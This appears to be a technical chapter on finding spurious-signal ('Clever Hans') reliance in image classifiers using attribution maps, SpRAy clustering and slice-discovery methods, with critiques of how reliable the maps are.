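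SpRAy clusters the maps because clustering the photographs would mostly group them by scene and colour. Two photographs of different scenes can produce nearly identical maps if the model uses the same corner of both.

### The horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in several areas of an image for a linear model. The second was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The two were almost equal on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images of horses above the rest) of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the neural network. Over all 20 classes, the neural network was clearly better, at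 72.1% against 60.0%.

The maps for horses differed much more than the scores. The neural network's relevance was on the horse and rider. For some images, most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was in the lower left corner, on a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs, all from a single online collection, had such a tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

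Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's output almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a sports car changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These edits are good evidence of reliance on the tag, but they cover a few images and give no rate, so they don't yield a spurious score for the classifier.

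Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the neural network. The same comparison was misleading for the wooden hurdles at riding competitions, because both classifiers did better on horses with hurdles but, according to the maps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The neural network's relevance was on the jumping horse and the rider's knees, and it may have done better because horses photographed from the front in mid-jump are easier to recognise.

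When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses, it separated four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in a portrait-format image
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in a landscape-format image

The tag probably formed two clusters because it falls in a different part of the common grid in each format, so the number of clusters may not match the number of signals. This was also an easy test, because the researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting individual maps. It shows that SpRAy can recover a known signal without being given its location. Neither the photographs nor the neural network's maps split into separate clusters.

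The Fisher vector classifier identified boats mostly by the water in the lower part of the image. The boats themselves often received negative relevance, apparently because they hid the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

### The aeroplane padding

The neural network was a better test, because SpRAy found a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps by hand. The maps for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps between the smallest eigenvalues, and in one small cluster the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had scaled each photograph to fit and filled the remaining space by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this produces a smooth blue strip, which the network was using as a cue.

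To check this, the researchers replaced the repeated pixels with a mirrored copy of the picture, a patch of sky blue, a random colour or random noise, and also tried cropping the image to a square. All of these changes lowered the average "aeroplane" score on photographs of aeroplanes, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least. The drop with noise is hard to interpret by itself, because a noisy border is unlike anything in the training data and could lower the score for other reasons. The results on photographs without aeroplanes are more convincing, because a plain border of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The increase was larger in landscape images, where the padding is at the top and bottom, as in the suspicious maps.

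In the attribution maps for aeroplanes, most of the relevance was on the aircraft, and Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network recognised aeroplanes only partly by the padding at the image border. They still warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might cause many false detections.

### The pinball player

Attribution maps can also reveal an unintended strategy when no data is mislabelled or badly collected. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that scored better than people at the Atari game Video Pinball. Its maps showed no relevance for the flippers, the paddles used to keep the ball on the table. The network controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table, never hard enough to trigger the game's tilt penalty.

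The model first moved the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. During this phase, the attribution maps showed relevance on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. The model then moved the ball to the top left and repeatedly sent it through a scoring passage. When SpRAy was applied to about 95 seconds of play, it separated the maps into three main clusters that matched these phases.

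Nudging the table is a legitimate way to get a high score in the video game, but a physical pinball machine would soon tilt. Someone watching the game would quickly see the nudging, but would need to watch much longer to be sure that the network never used the flippers.

### Extending the method to a thousand classes

A person can plot the eigenvalues for each of 20 classes and look for gaps, but doing this for the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet benchmark would take much longer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) automates the choice of which classes to inspect. The eigenvectors that SpRAy has already computed give each map a position in a space where clusters are easier to see. The method clusters the maps in this space in several ways and scores each clustering by how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside them. The average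 of these scores is the class's separability score, and a person starts with the highest-scoring classes.

Applied to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the method led them to a varied set of artefacts:

| Class | Feature that received the relevance |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and a second watermark at the bottom right |
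| Mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
| Laptop | A lid rendered from one fixed angle, with different pictures printed on it |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male upper bodies |

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained an artefact. Within the top 20, the score predicted artefacts well. In the other two sets it did little better than chance, and a few of the lowest-scoring classes contained artefacts too. The ranking is therefore a sensible way to choose which classes to inspect first, but a low score does not rule out an artefact.

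A high score can also have a harmless cause. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The cluster of upper bodies ranked third out of 32, so an auditor who checked only the first cluster would have missed it.

Some artefacts also mattered less than their maps suggested. When the researchers added the garbage truck watermark to every validation image, accuracy hardly changed, which surprised them. But adding a pattern of puzzle pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle" caused accuracy to collapse. A cluster of maps had pointed to each artefact, but only the edited images showed how much their effects on accuracy differed. Accuracy over many classes is still an indirect measure of reliance, because a watermark could raise the score for "garbage truck" without often changing the prediction.

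A small experiment with handwritten digits shows that SpRAy can miss a signal a network relies on. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, each with 20% of the images of one digit coloured and all other images white, and trained a network on each version. The networks were 98 to 99% accurate on clean images. The researchers then coloured every validation image to see which networks depended on the colour. Accuracy fell below 30% for the networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s or 9s, and their maps split clearly into coloured and white images. The network trained with coloured 8s also tended to label coloured digits as 8, but SpRAy missed it because its separability score was close to zero. For the digit 1, the maps separated well although colour affected the predictions comparatively little.

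Simpler methods may do worse. *Spectral Signature*, which was designed to catch deliberate tampering with training data, searches for outliers in a network's internal activations. Anders and colleagues tested it on small photographs, some of which had a grey patch added. It perfectly detected patched images from other classes that had been relabelled "airplane". When they instead patched a quarter of the genuine aeroplanes, it did no better than chance, because the network's activations for a patched aeroplane resemble those for other aeroplanes.

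### Models trained without labels

Many developers now fit a small classifier to the output of a model that has learned to represent images or text without labels, instead of training one from scratch. If the base model has picked up an unintended signal, the flaw can pass to every system built on it.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanation methods based on LRP to look for reliance on unintended signals in unsupervised models, and found it to be widespread. The paper argues that researchers have mostly studied this problem in supervised models, even though many applications depend on unsupervised ones. Suppose a base model for X-rays represents the hospital's metal token in detail and the lungs only roughly. A classifier trained on its output would get little information about anything except the token, even if the classifier's developers had chosen their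 labelled scans carefully. Repairing that classifier would not fix others that use the same base model.

An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), examined anomaly detectors, which learn what normal examples look like and flag anything that departs from them. It compared the detectors' attribution maps with the pixels that annotators had marked as the actual defect. Every type of detector studied sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason, flagging a damaged object because of something elsewhere in the picture, and each type did so in its own way. Combining several detectors reduced the problem and improved the results.

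An auditor should therefore search the base model as well as the layers added on top. Even if the developer says "we only trained the last layer", that rules out few unintended signals.

### Comparing maps with a model of the suspected signal

With SpRAy, a person must decide which clusters are suspicious, which is hard when the signal is spread over the image or when nobody knows what it looks like, as with traces of a patient's sex in an X-ray. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, use additional models as a guide. The auditor must already suspect some attribute, such as sex or hospital, and have a label for it. The method shows where in the image the model's evidence overlaps with evidence for that attribute.

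The method needs three models of the same design. The first is the model under audit. The second, the reference, learns the same task from data in which the attribute is roughly balanced across the labels, so using the attribute helps it much less in predicting them. The third learns to predict the attribute. For each image, the auditor computes an attribution map from each model, divides each map into a grid and ranks the cells by their average attribution.

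The audited model and the attribute model might emphasise the same cells for a harmless reason, such as the face being in the middle of every photograph. The method therefore removes whatever the reference model's ranking can explain from both of their rankings, and correlates what remains. This is a partial correlation:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{r_{ta} - r_{tr}\, r_{ar}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tr}^2)(1-r_{ar}^2)}}$$

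The letters t, a and r stand for the audited task model, the attribute model and the reference, and r_ta is the ordinary correlation between the rankings of t and a. Suppose r_ta is 0.6. If both rankings correlate at 0.7 with the reference, the partial correlation is only 0.22, so most of the agreement comes from regions that the reference also emphasises. If they correlate at 0.3 with the reference, the partial correlation is 0.56, which is much more suspicious.

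Each cell's contribution to this correlation gives a shortcut map for the image. A second map, computed in a similar way, shows where the audited model agrees with the reference after allowing for the attribute. Achara and colleagues then cluster the pairs of maps. An earlier version of the method averaged over the whole dataset, which could hide a pattern that occurs in only some images.

The researchers tested the method on five image datasets in which they had deliberately introduced correlations. In the chest X-ray set, 90% of the patients with fluid around the lungs were female and 90% of those without it were male. The shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the task maps concentrated on the lungs. In photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the attribute was gender, the task maps covered the hair and the shortcut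 maps covered the clothing and background. The groups also helped locate errors. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half. The top 20% of the ranked images contained well over 20% of the errors in that half.

Tests of whether the model uses the highlighted regions gave mixed results. On X-rays, one of the audited networks had a gap of 41 percentage points between its accuracy on its best and worst groups. Masking the cells ranked highest by each image's own shortcut map reduced the gap by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 points for masking random cells. When the maps were averaged by cluster, masking reduced the gap by 5.9 points, almost the same as the 5.7 points for random cells. On the bird dataset, masking made the gap larger. Interventions inside the network worked better. Damping the shortcut regions and amplifying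 the task regions together, guided by the cluster maps, reduced the gap on average for all five datasets. For some networks, though, the reduction was no larger than the variation between training runs.

The method is demanding because it needs three models and a balanced training set, and it cannot discover an attribute that nobody has labelled. Achara and colleagues suggest using other techniques to propose attributes first. The maps also need careful reading, because a cell can count towards the shortcut whether both models rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower. Some signals, such as the staining of tissue samples, affect the whole image, so there may be no particular region to find.

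### Choices that affect the result

The attribution rule matters most, since clustering can't recover information that the maps lack. Under the basic LRP rule, an input of zero receives no relevance because it contributes nothing. If the software codes black as zero, the maps for a model that relies on a black border will show no relevance on the border. Atari games have black backgrounds, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different rule at the lowest layer. Many programs also add up the relevance of the red, green and blue channels for display, but Anders and colleagues kept them separate in the digit experiment because the colour was the signal.

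Gradient maps, a popular alternative to LRP, score each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the output. In the game Breakout, LRP assigned relevance to the tunnel that the network was digging through a wall of bricks, while gradient maps assigned it none. The maps are worth computing with at least two methods. If a cluster appears under only one, the auditor should suspect the method before drawing conclusions about the model.

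Grid size determines how closely two maps must agree in location. With a very coarse grid, a small tag shares a cell with the horse's legs, and the two strategies merge. If the tag shifts by a few pixels between images, a very fine grid can split one strategy into several clusters that show the same object in slightly different places. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, but their tag stayed near the bottom of the image. No grid size would help much with a watermark that appears at random positions, because maps with relevance in different cells are no more similar to one another than to any other map.

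For signals that move around or change shape, it may help to compute the attributions at a deeper layer, where the network's representation of an object depends less on its exact position. Anders and colleagues found that the laptop and mountain bike classes separated best at the input, while swimming trunks separated best at an intermediate layer. If the layer is poorly chosen, the maps don't separate into clusters, and an auditor could easily mistake this for evidence that the model uses no unintended signal. Comparing the separability score across several layers within one class gives some protection against this mistake.

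Using too few clusters merges a rare strategy with a common one, while using too many splits one strategy across several clusters. When the eigenvalues rise without a jump, no number of clusters is clearly right. Anders and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 32 and averaged the scores. The number of neighbours also limits how small a separate group can be. If each map links to its six nearest neighbours and a signal occurs in fewer than seven images, the maps of those images must also link to maps of images without the signal.

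None of these settings helps if the model uses the same signal in the same place for every image of a class. All the maps would be alike, and SpRAy would return one cluster with no gap, as it might for a model that always used the horse. An auditor should therefore examine the largest cluster of each class as closely as the unusual ones, and also check the class's average map. For boats, the Fisher vector classifier's average map had most of its positive relevance at the bottom of the image, where the water was.

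## How reliable attribution maps are for this task

SpRAy groups attribution maps, so its results can be no better than the maps. A map will mislead an auditor if it gives high relevance to a tag the model ignores, or low relevance to one the model uses. These errors are hard to detect in an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain which signals it relies on. Researchers therefore plant a signal in the training data, confirm that a model relies on it, and then check whether the maps highlight it.

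Doubts about the maps are older than these tests. Some attribution methods alter the backward pass so that it keeps only positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues cite four papers from 2016 to 2019, among them *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which showed that maps of this kind do not depend on the weights in the network's higher layers. The model's decision does depend on those weights, so a map that stays the same when they change is a poor guide to the decision.

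Other early studies did report that maps had revealed unintended signals. But the investigators usually knew or suspected the signal beforehand, and people without that knowledge often struggled to find a model's errors. Adebayo and colleagues designed their experiment to resolve this conflict.

### A planted tag, stripe or blur

The researchers used hand X-rays to be sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children who had not reached puberty. Models trained on these images had a spurious score above 0.85. The comparison ("clean") models scored below 0.1 for every signal.

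The experiment covered four gradient-based attribution methods but not LRP. The first was plain gradient maps. The second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, and the third, Integrated Gradients, adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. The fourth, Guided Backpropagation, keeps only the positive gradients during the backward pass, so it belongs to the family that the earlier papers had criticised.

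Each measure in the experiment scores how similar two maps are, with a score close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

- **Known signal:** the reliant model's map for a tagged image, compared with an ideal map that has all its relevance on the tag. A high value is good.
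- **Unknown signal:** the reliant model's map for an untagged image, compared with the clean model's map for the same image. A high value is bad, because an auditor who had only untagged images would notice nothing odd.
- **False alarm:** the clean model's map for a tagged image, compared with the reliant model's map for that image. A high value is bad.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** the clean model's map for a tagged image, compared with the ideal map for a reliant model. A high value is again bad.

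For the tag in the hand X-rays, the results were:

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

When a model relies on a visible tag, the maps usually show it, provided the auditor looks at tagged images (first column). However, the clean models' maps also put much of their relevance on the tag (last column), even though adding a tag rarely changed those models' predictions. In the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean models were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of reliant models (0.71).

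Guided Backpropagation has the highest value in every column. It was the best method at showing a known tag, but its maps looked much the same whichever model they came from, as expected from the earlier papers.

The blurred background was harder to detect. Even when the blur was present and the model relied on it, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The blur figures are therefore less trustworthy than the tag figures.

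Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. Their results support this less well than they support the finding about false alarms. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the reliant and clean models' maps on untagged images was between 0.32 and 0.42 across the datasets, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. But two clean models that start from different random weights will also produce somewhat different maps, and the paper doesn't report how different, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the tag. In practice, an auditor seldom has a clean model for comparison anyway.

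### What people concluded from the maps

Similarity scores don't measure how people interpret a map, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. Each participant saw a dog-breed model's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on an unintended signal.

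One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw the results of concept activation, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user supplies, such as "tag". A third saw the training images with the most influence on each prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
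|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When participants had not been told about the signal, none of the explanations led them to reject the model that relied on it. Among participants who had been told, only the concept activation group rejected the model. Concept activation has an advantage here because someone must name the tag as a concept before the method can score it.

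SmoothGrad maps do seem to have made participants who knew nothing of the signal less sure of the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. They gave the clean model a median rating of 4 and the reliant one a 3, while the control group gave both a 4. About a quarter of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field, so an experienced auditor with a week to work might do better.

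### A watermark that the model does not use

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether a watermark gets high relevance because the model has learned to use it or only because it stands out in the picture. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, the watermark, a pale, translucent logo, appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in the third version on none. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

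They confirmed reliance using AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen dog picture above a randomly chosen cat picture, multiplied here by 100 so that guessing scores 50. The confounded models scored 92.3 on test images with the same watermark pattern, 79.0 when the watermark was balanced and 86.3 when it was absent. The models trained on balanced data scored between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three test sets. Only the confounded models, which had learned from the watermark, did clearly worse when its pattern changed.

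If the maps reflected this difference, the watermark should get much more relevance in the confounded models than in the others. Clark and colleagues measured the average importance of a pixel in the watermark, divided by the average over the whole image, so that 1 means nothing special. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark added:

| Attribution method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
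|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, small constant in the denominator | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, positive and negative parts weighted separately | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark under all three conditions, most strongly in models trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, gave 1.79.

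Across all three training conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the model was trained on confounded or balanced data explained 2% to 3%. Including the models that had never seen a watermark raises the share explained by training condition to between 8% and 31%. This doesn't help an auditor, because the maps assigned the watermark more importance in those models than in the others, even though those models could not have learned to use it as a clue.

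The 3% figure probably makes the maps look a little worse than they are, because Clark and colleagues calculated it over pictures with and without the watermark, and those without it could be expected to show little difference. On watermarked cats, the second form of LRP showed a real gap, with ratios of 2.11 for confounded models and 1.77 for balanced ones. But an auditor normally has only one model and one ratio, and a ratio of about 2 could come from a model that depends on the watermark or from one that has never encountered it.

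The maps also missed the absence of a watermark, which in the confounded dataset is evidence for "cat", just as its presence is evidence for "dog". On pictures without the watermark, the confounded models' ratio for the area where it would appear was between 1.00 and 1.17. Someone who looked only at maps of unmarked cats would have had no reason to suspect that part of the picture.

### Brightness, edges and suppression

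Part of the explanation is how software stores brightness. The basic LRP rule gives no relevance to an input of zero, so it favors a pale watermark when black is stored as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues reversed this coding and trained new models. The pictures contained the same information, and the models performed about as well as before. But under Gradient SHAP and the first form of LRP, the watermarked area now got less relevance than the same area without a watermark. It generally still got more under Deconvolution and the second form of LRP, presumably because of the watermark's sharp edges.

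A second experiment trained models to tell animals from vehicles, using the lightness of the whole picture as the signal. In the confounded dataset, half the animal pictures were darker than normal and half the vehicle pictures were lighter. The AUROC of models trained on this dataset fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced data, a much larger drop than with the watermark. Four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more relevance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of which dataset the model was trained on. Deconvolution instead gave lightness more relevance in altered pictures, dark or light, and did so only when the model was trained on the confounded data. An auditor would want this behavior, but deconvolution had failed with the watermark.

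A model can also have a legitimate use for a watermark that carries no information about the label. Suppose one pixel shows an animal through a translucent watermark and has a brightness of 2, with 1 from the animal and 1 from the watermark. A nearby pixel shows only the watermark and has a brightness of 1. A model that subtracts the second pixel from the first outputs 1, the brightness of the animal alone. Without the watermark, the pixels are 1 and 0, and the output is still 1.

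This model doesn't rely on the watermark, because adding or removing it never changes the output. But the basic LRP rule gives the first pixel a relevance of 2 and the second −1, so a third of the total absolute relevance is on the second pixel, which shows only the watermark. Statisticians call an input like the second pixel a *suppressor*.

Salience (how much the watermark stands out) explains Clark and colleagues' results better than suppression does. If suppression were the main explanation, models trained on balanced watermarks should have given the watermarks more importance than models that had never seen any, but these models gave them less. Clark and colleagues accept that what the model has learned still plays some part.

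### What survives of the horse tag

Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes with attribution maps, and discuss the horse tag in particular. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the tag by cutting and pasting it, so that finding never depended on the map alone. Their neural network's maps placed relevance on the horse and rider. If the tag attracted relevance just by standing out, both classifiers' maps should have highlighted it. The two classifiers had very different designs, so the comparison isn't clean, but the difference between their maps is hard to explain by salience alone.

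Clark and colleagues can also fairly be criticized for taking the absolute values of their maps, which discards the sign of the relevance. In a model that has learned "watermark means dog", the watermark should count towards "dog" even in a picture of a cat. In a model trained on balanced data, it might count in either direction and roughly cancel out over many pictures, a difference that absolute values hide.

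Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiling faces, with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. On a bold watermark, the relevance was positive for "smiling" and negative for "not smiling", so the sign showed which way the watermark pushed the decision. An audit should therefore keep the sign, but it won't settle every case. The watermark always has negative relevance in the subtracting model above, even though that model doesn't rely on it.

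### Whether the criticisms apply to SpRAy

Adebayo and colleagues' test for unknown signals uses only images that lack the signal. SpRAy groups the attribution maps of all the images in a class, including any tagged photographs, even if the auditor doesn't know about the tag. So the poor results on untagged images don't count directly against SpRAy, as long as the signal occurs in the data it examines.

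The watermark results are a bigger problem for SpRAy. In every training condition, the importance ratios for pictures with and without a watermark formed clearly separate distributions, one around 2 and the other around 1. Clark and colleagues didn't run SpRAy, but a method that groups similar maps might well put the watermarked pictures in their own cluster even when the model doesn't use the watermark. The auditor would then mistake a property of the dataset for a strategy of the model.

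A simple control is to cluster something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the photographs themselves or the output of an edge filter. If the same cluster appears there, finding it in the attribution maps is weak evidence about the model. The horse study passes part of this test, since the Fisher vector classifier's maps separated into clusters but the photographs and the neural network's maps did not.

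Many methods for repairing a model need to know which group each training image belongs to, but real datasets rarely record this. Delzer and Bender therefore tried SpRAy as a source of group labels. They ran these repair methods once with the true labels and once with labels taken from SpRAy's clusters.

SpRAy worked well on handwritten digits where half of the zeros were red and all the remaining images were white. The maps for zeros formed two distinct clusters, one where the network relied on colour and one where it relied on shape. This is close to the easiest possible case, with a simple signal and two groups of equal size. The study as a whole was about harder conditions, with little data and a signal that almost always goes with the label. Delzer and Bender conclude that under these conditions SpRAy struggles with complex features and severe imbalance.

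Small groups are hard for SpRAy to find because it links each map to a fixed number of neighbours. If a class has 300 images and 1% of them lack the signal, only three maps can show what the model does without it, and most of their links will be to maps in the larger group. Complex features are also hard because they can lack a single place or shape in a photograph, as with a person's gender, one of the signals in the study. Even so, Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative for finding the groups, except labelling the images by hand.

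### A more favourable result

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, defend the maps, or at least the information in them. They criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. When they replaced the maps with pure noise, the unknown-signal measure was 0.996, almost the same as the 0.991 for artificial maps built to be ideal, so it is a poor test of whether a method works. But the two teams must have computed similarity differently, since Adebayo and colleagues put the similarity of two random images below 0.00023. At the very least, the numbers depend heavily on the settings.

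Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict from one explanation whether the explained model relies on the planted signal. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is chance. For each signal, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 of each.

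The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image. With Integrated Gradients maps, accuracy on dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, was 80% for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise. On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered scenes of solid objects, accuracy was between 99% and 100% for all three.

Surprisingly, the classifier reached 59% to 69% on dSprites and at least 98% on 3dshapes even when the maps came from images that lacked the planted signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. A person sees nothing unusual in these maps. This suggests that people fail to detect reliance partly because they miss evidence in the maps, and that Adebayo and colleagues were too pessimistic if they meant that such maps contain no trace of it.

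This is much less clearly useful to an auditor. The classifier was trained on 70 models that relied on the same signal it was meant to detect, so the signal was "unknown" only in that the test image didn't show it. An auditor who knew the signal well enough to train 70 such models could just add it to some images and compute the spurious score. The reliant and clean models also came from different training data, and the classifier may have detected some other effect of that difference. A more useful experiment would train the classifier on many planted signals and test it on a new kind. If that worked, auditors could use the classifier to find unknown signals.

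### From a map to a hypothesis

An auditor can use a map to form a hypothesis about what the model relies on, and should then test it by other means. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing maps for images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class associated with it. Running an edge filter on the same images also helps. If a mark is prominent in the filter's output too, the map adds little to what the auditor could see in the photograph.

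The hypothesis should be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The model looks at the corner" is too vague, whereas "Pasting this tag onto a picture of a car will raise the score for horse" specifies an edit, an input and the expected direction of change. A few dozen edited images are enough for a first check. Until that check is done, an audit report should list the tag as a suspicion, not a finding. Anders and colleagues' watermark on garbage trucks shows why, since it was prominent in the maps but hardly changed accuracy when they added it to every image.

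False alarms are therefore tolerable at this stage, because the auditor can rule each one out with a round of editing. Misses are worse, because if the maps show nothing odd about a blurred background, nobody will think to sharpen it and see whether the prediction changes. The auditor should still run the edits for signals that were already on the list, even when no map looks suspicious.

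## Finding suspect groups and features without labels

Some signals aren't on any list of suspected signals and don't stand out in attribution maps. A model that relies on one should fail where the signal points to the wrong class, so an auditor can search the model's errors for examples with something in common. The model must also encode the signal in its internal activations, so the auditor can search those too. Neither search requires labels for the signal, but a person or another model has to interpret the results.

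### Clustering a model's errors

*Slice discovery* algorithms take a trained classifier and a labelled evaluation set, and return *slices*, which are sets of similar examples on which the classifier makes many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) motivates the task with classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, and some classifiers have learned to look for the tube. These classifiers often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, which could be fatal. An auditor who knew which scans showed drains could measure accuracy on the others, but scans rarely come with that information.

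Their algorithm, DOMINO, has three steps:

1. Embed each image, which means turning it into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. For photographs, DOMINO uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to place each picture close to text that describes it.
2. Cluster the images by their embedding, their correct label and the classifier's prediction, all at once.
3. Describe each cluster in words, by finding the phrase whose own embedding fits it best.

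The second step assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster has a typical location and spread among the embeddings, and its own frequencies of labels and predictions. The algorithm looks for the clusters that make the data most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i is its correct label, ŷ_i is the classifier's prediction, and P(S_j) is the share of images in cluster j. γ sets how much the labels and predictions affect the clusters. If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on appearance, and one might contain all the horses on beaches, whether or not the classifier recognised them. If γ is very large, appearance hardly matters, and a cluster might contain every horse that the classifier missed. With a value in between, DOMINO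 could find the horses on beaches that the classifier missed.

In the third step, DOMINO averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of missed horses would probably be "horse". In tests on photographs, the top-ranked phrase was the right name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of the groups the researchers had planted, depending on the type of group.

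*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's activations in place of CLIP. PlaneSpot compresses them to two numbers per image, because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third. It clusters the images of one class at a time and ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors in 40 images scores 10, and one with 3 errors in 3 images scores 3. PlaneSpot doesn't describe its clusters, so a person has to work out what the images in each one share.

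### How many planted groups the algorithms recover

Both teams tested their methods on classifiers with known weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, the planted group was rare in the training data; in others, many of its labels were wrong; in the rest, the label correlated with another attribute, as collapsed lungs do with drains. DOMINO recovered the planted group in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

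Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to detect squares in synthetic images of coloured shapes. They planted weaknesses by mislabelling every training image in a chosen group, such as the images with both a square and a circle. They counted a group as found if a method's slices together covered at least 80% of the group's images, considering only slices in which at least 80% of the images belonged to the group. They repeated the test on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

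| Test images | Groups recovered by DOMINO | Groups recovered by PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 64% | 88% |
| COCO photographs | 38% | 48% |

These percentages aren't comparable with DOMINO's 36%, because the two benchmarks count success differently. They probably overstate the share of weaknesses an audit would find. Recovery fell as the number of planted groups rose from one to three, often because a method merged several groups into one slice, and a real model may have far more than three weaknesses. Few of the slices the methods reported on the synthetic images were spurious (2% for PlaneSpot and 7% for DOMINO). Nobody can calculate that rate for real photographs, because a slice that matches no planted group may still be a genuine weakness.

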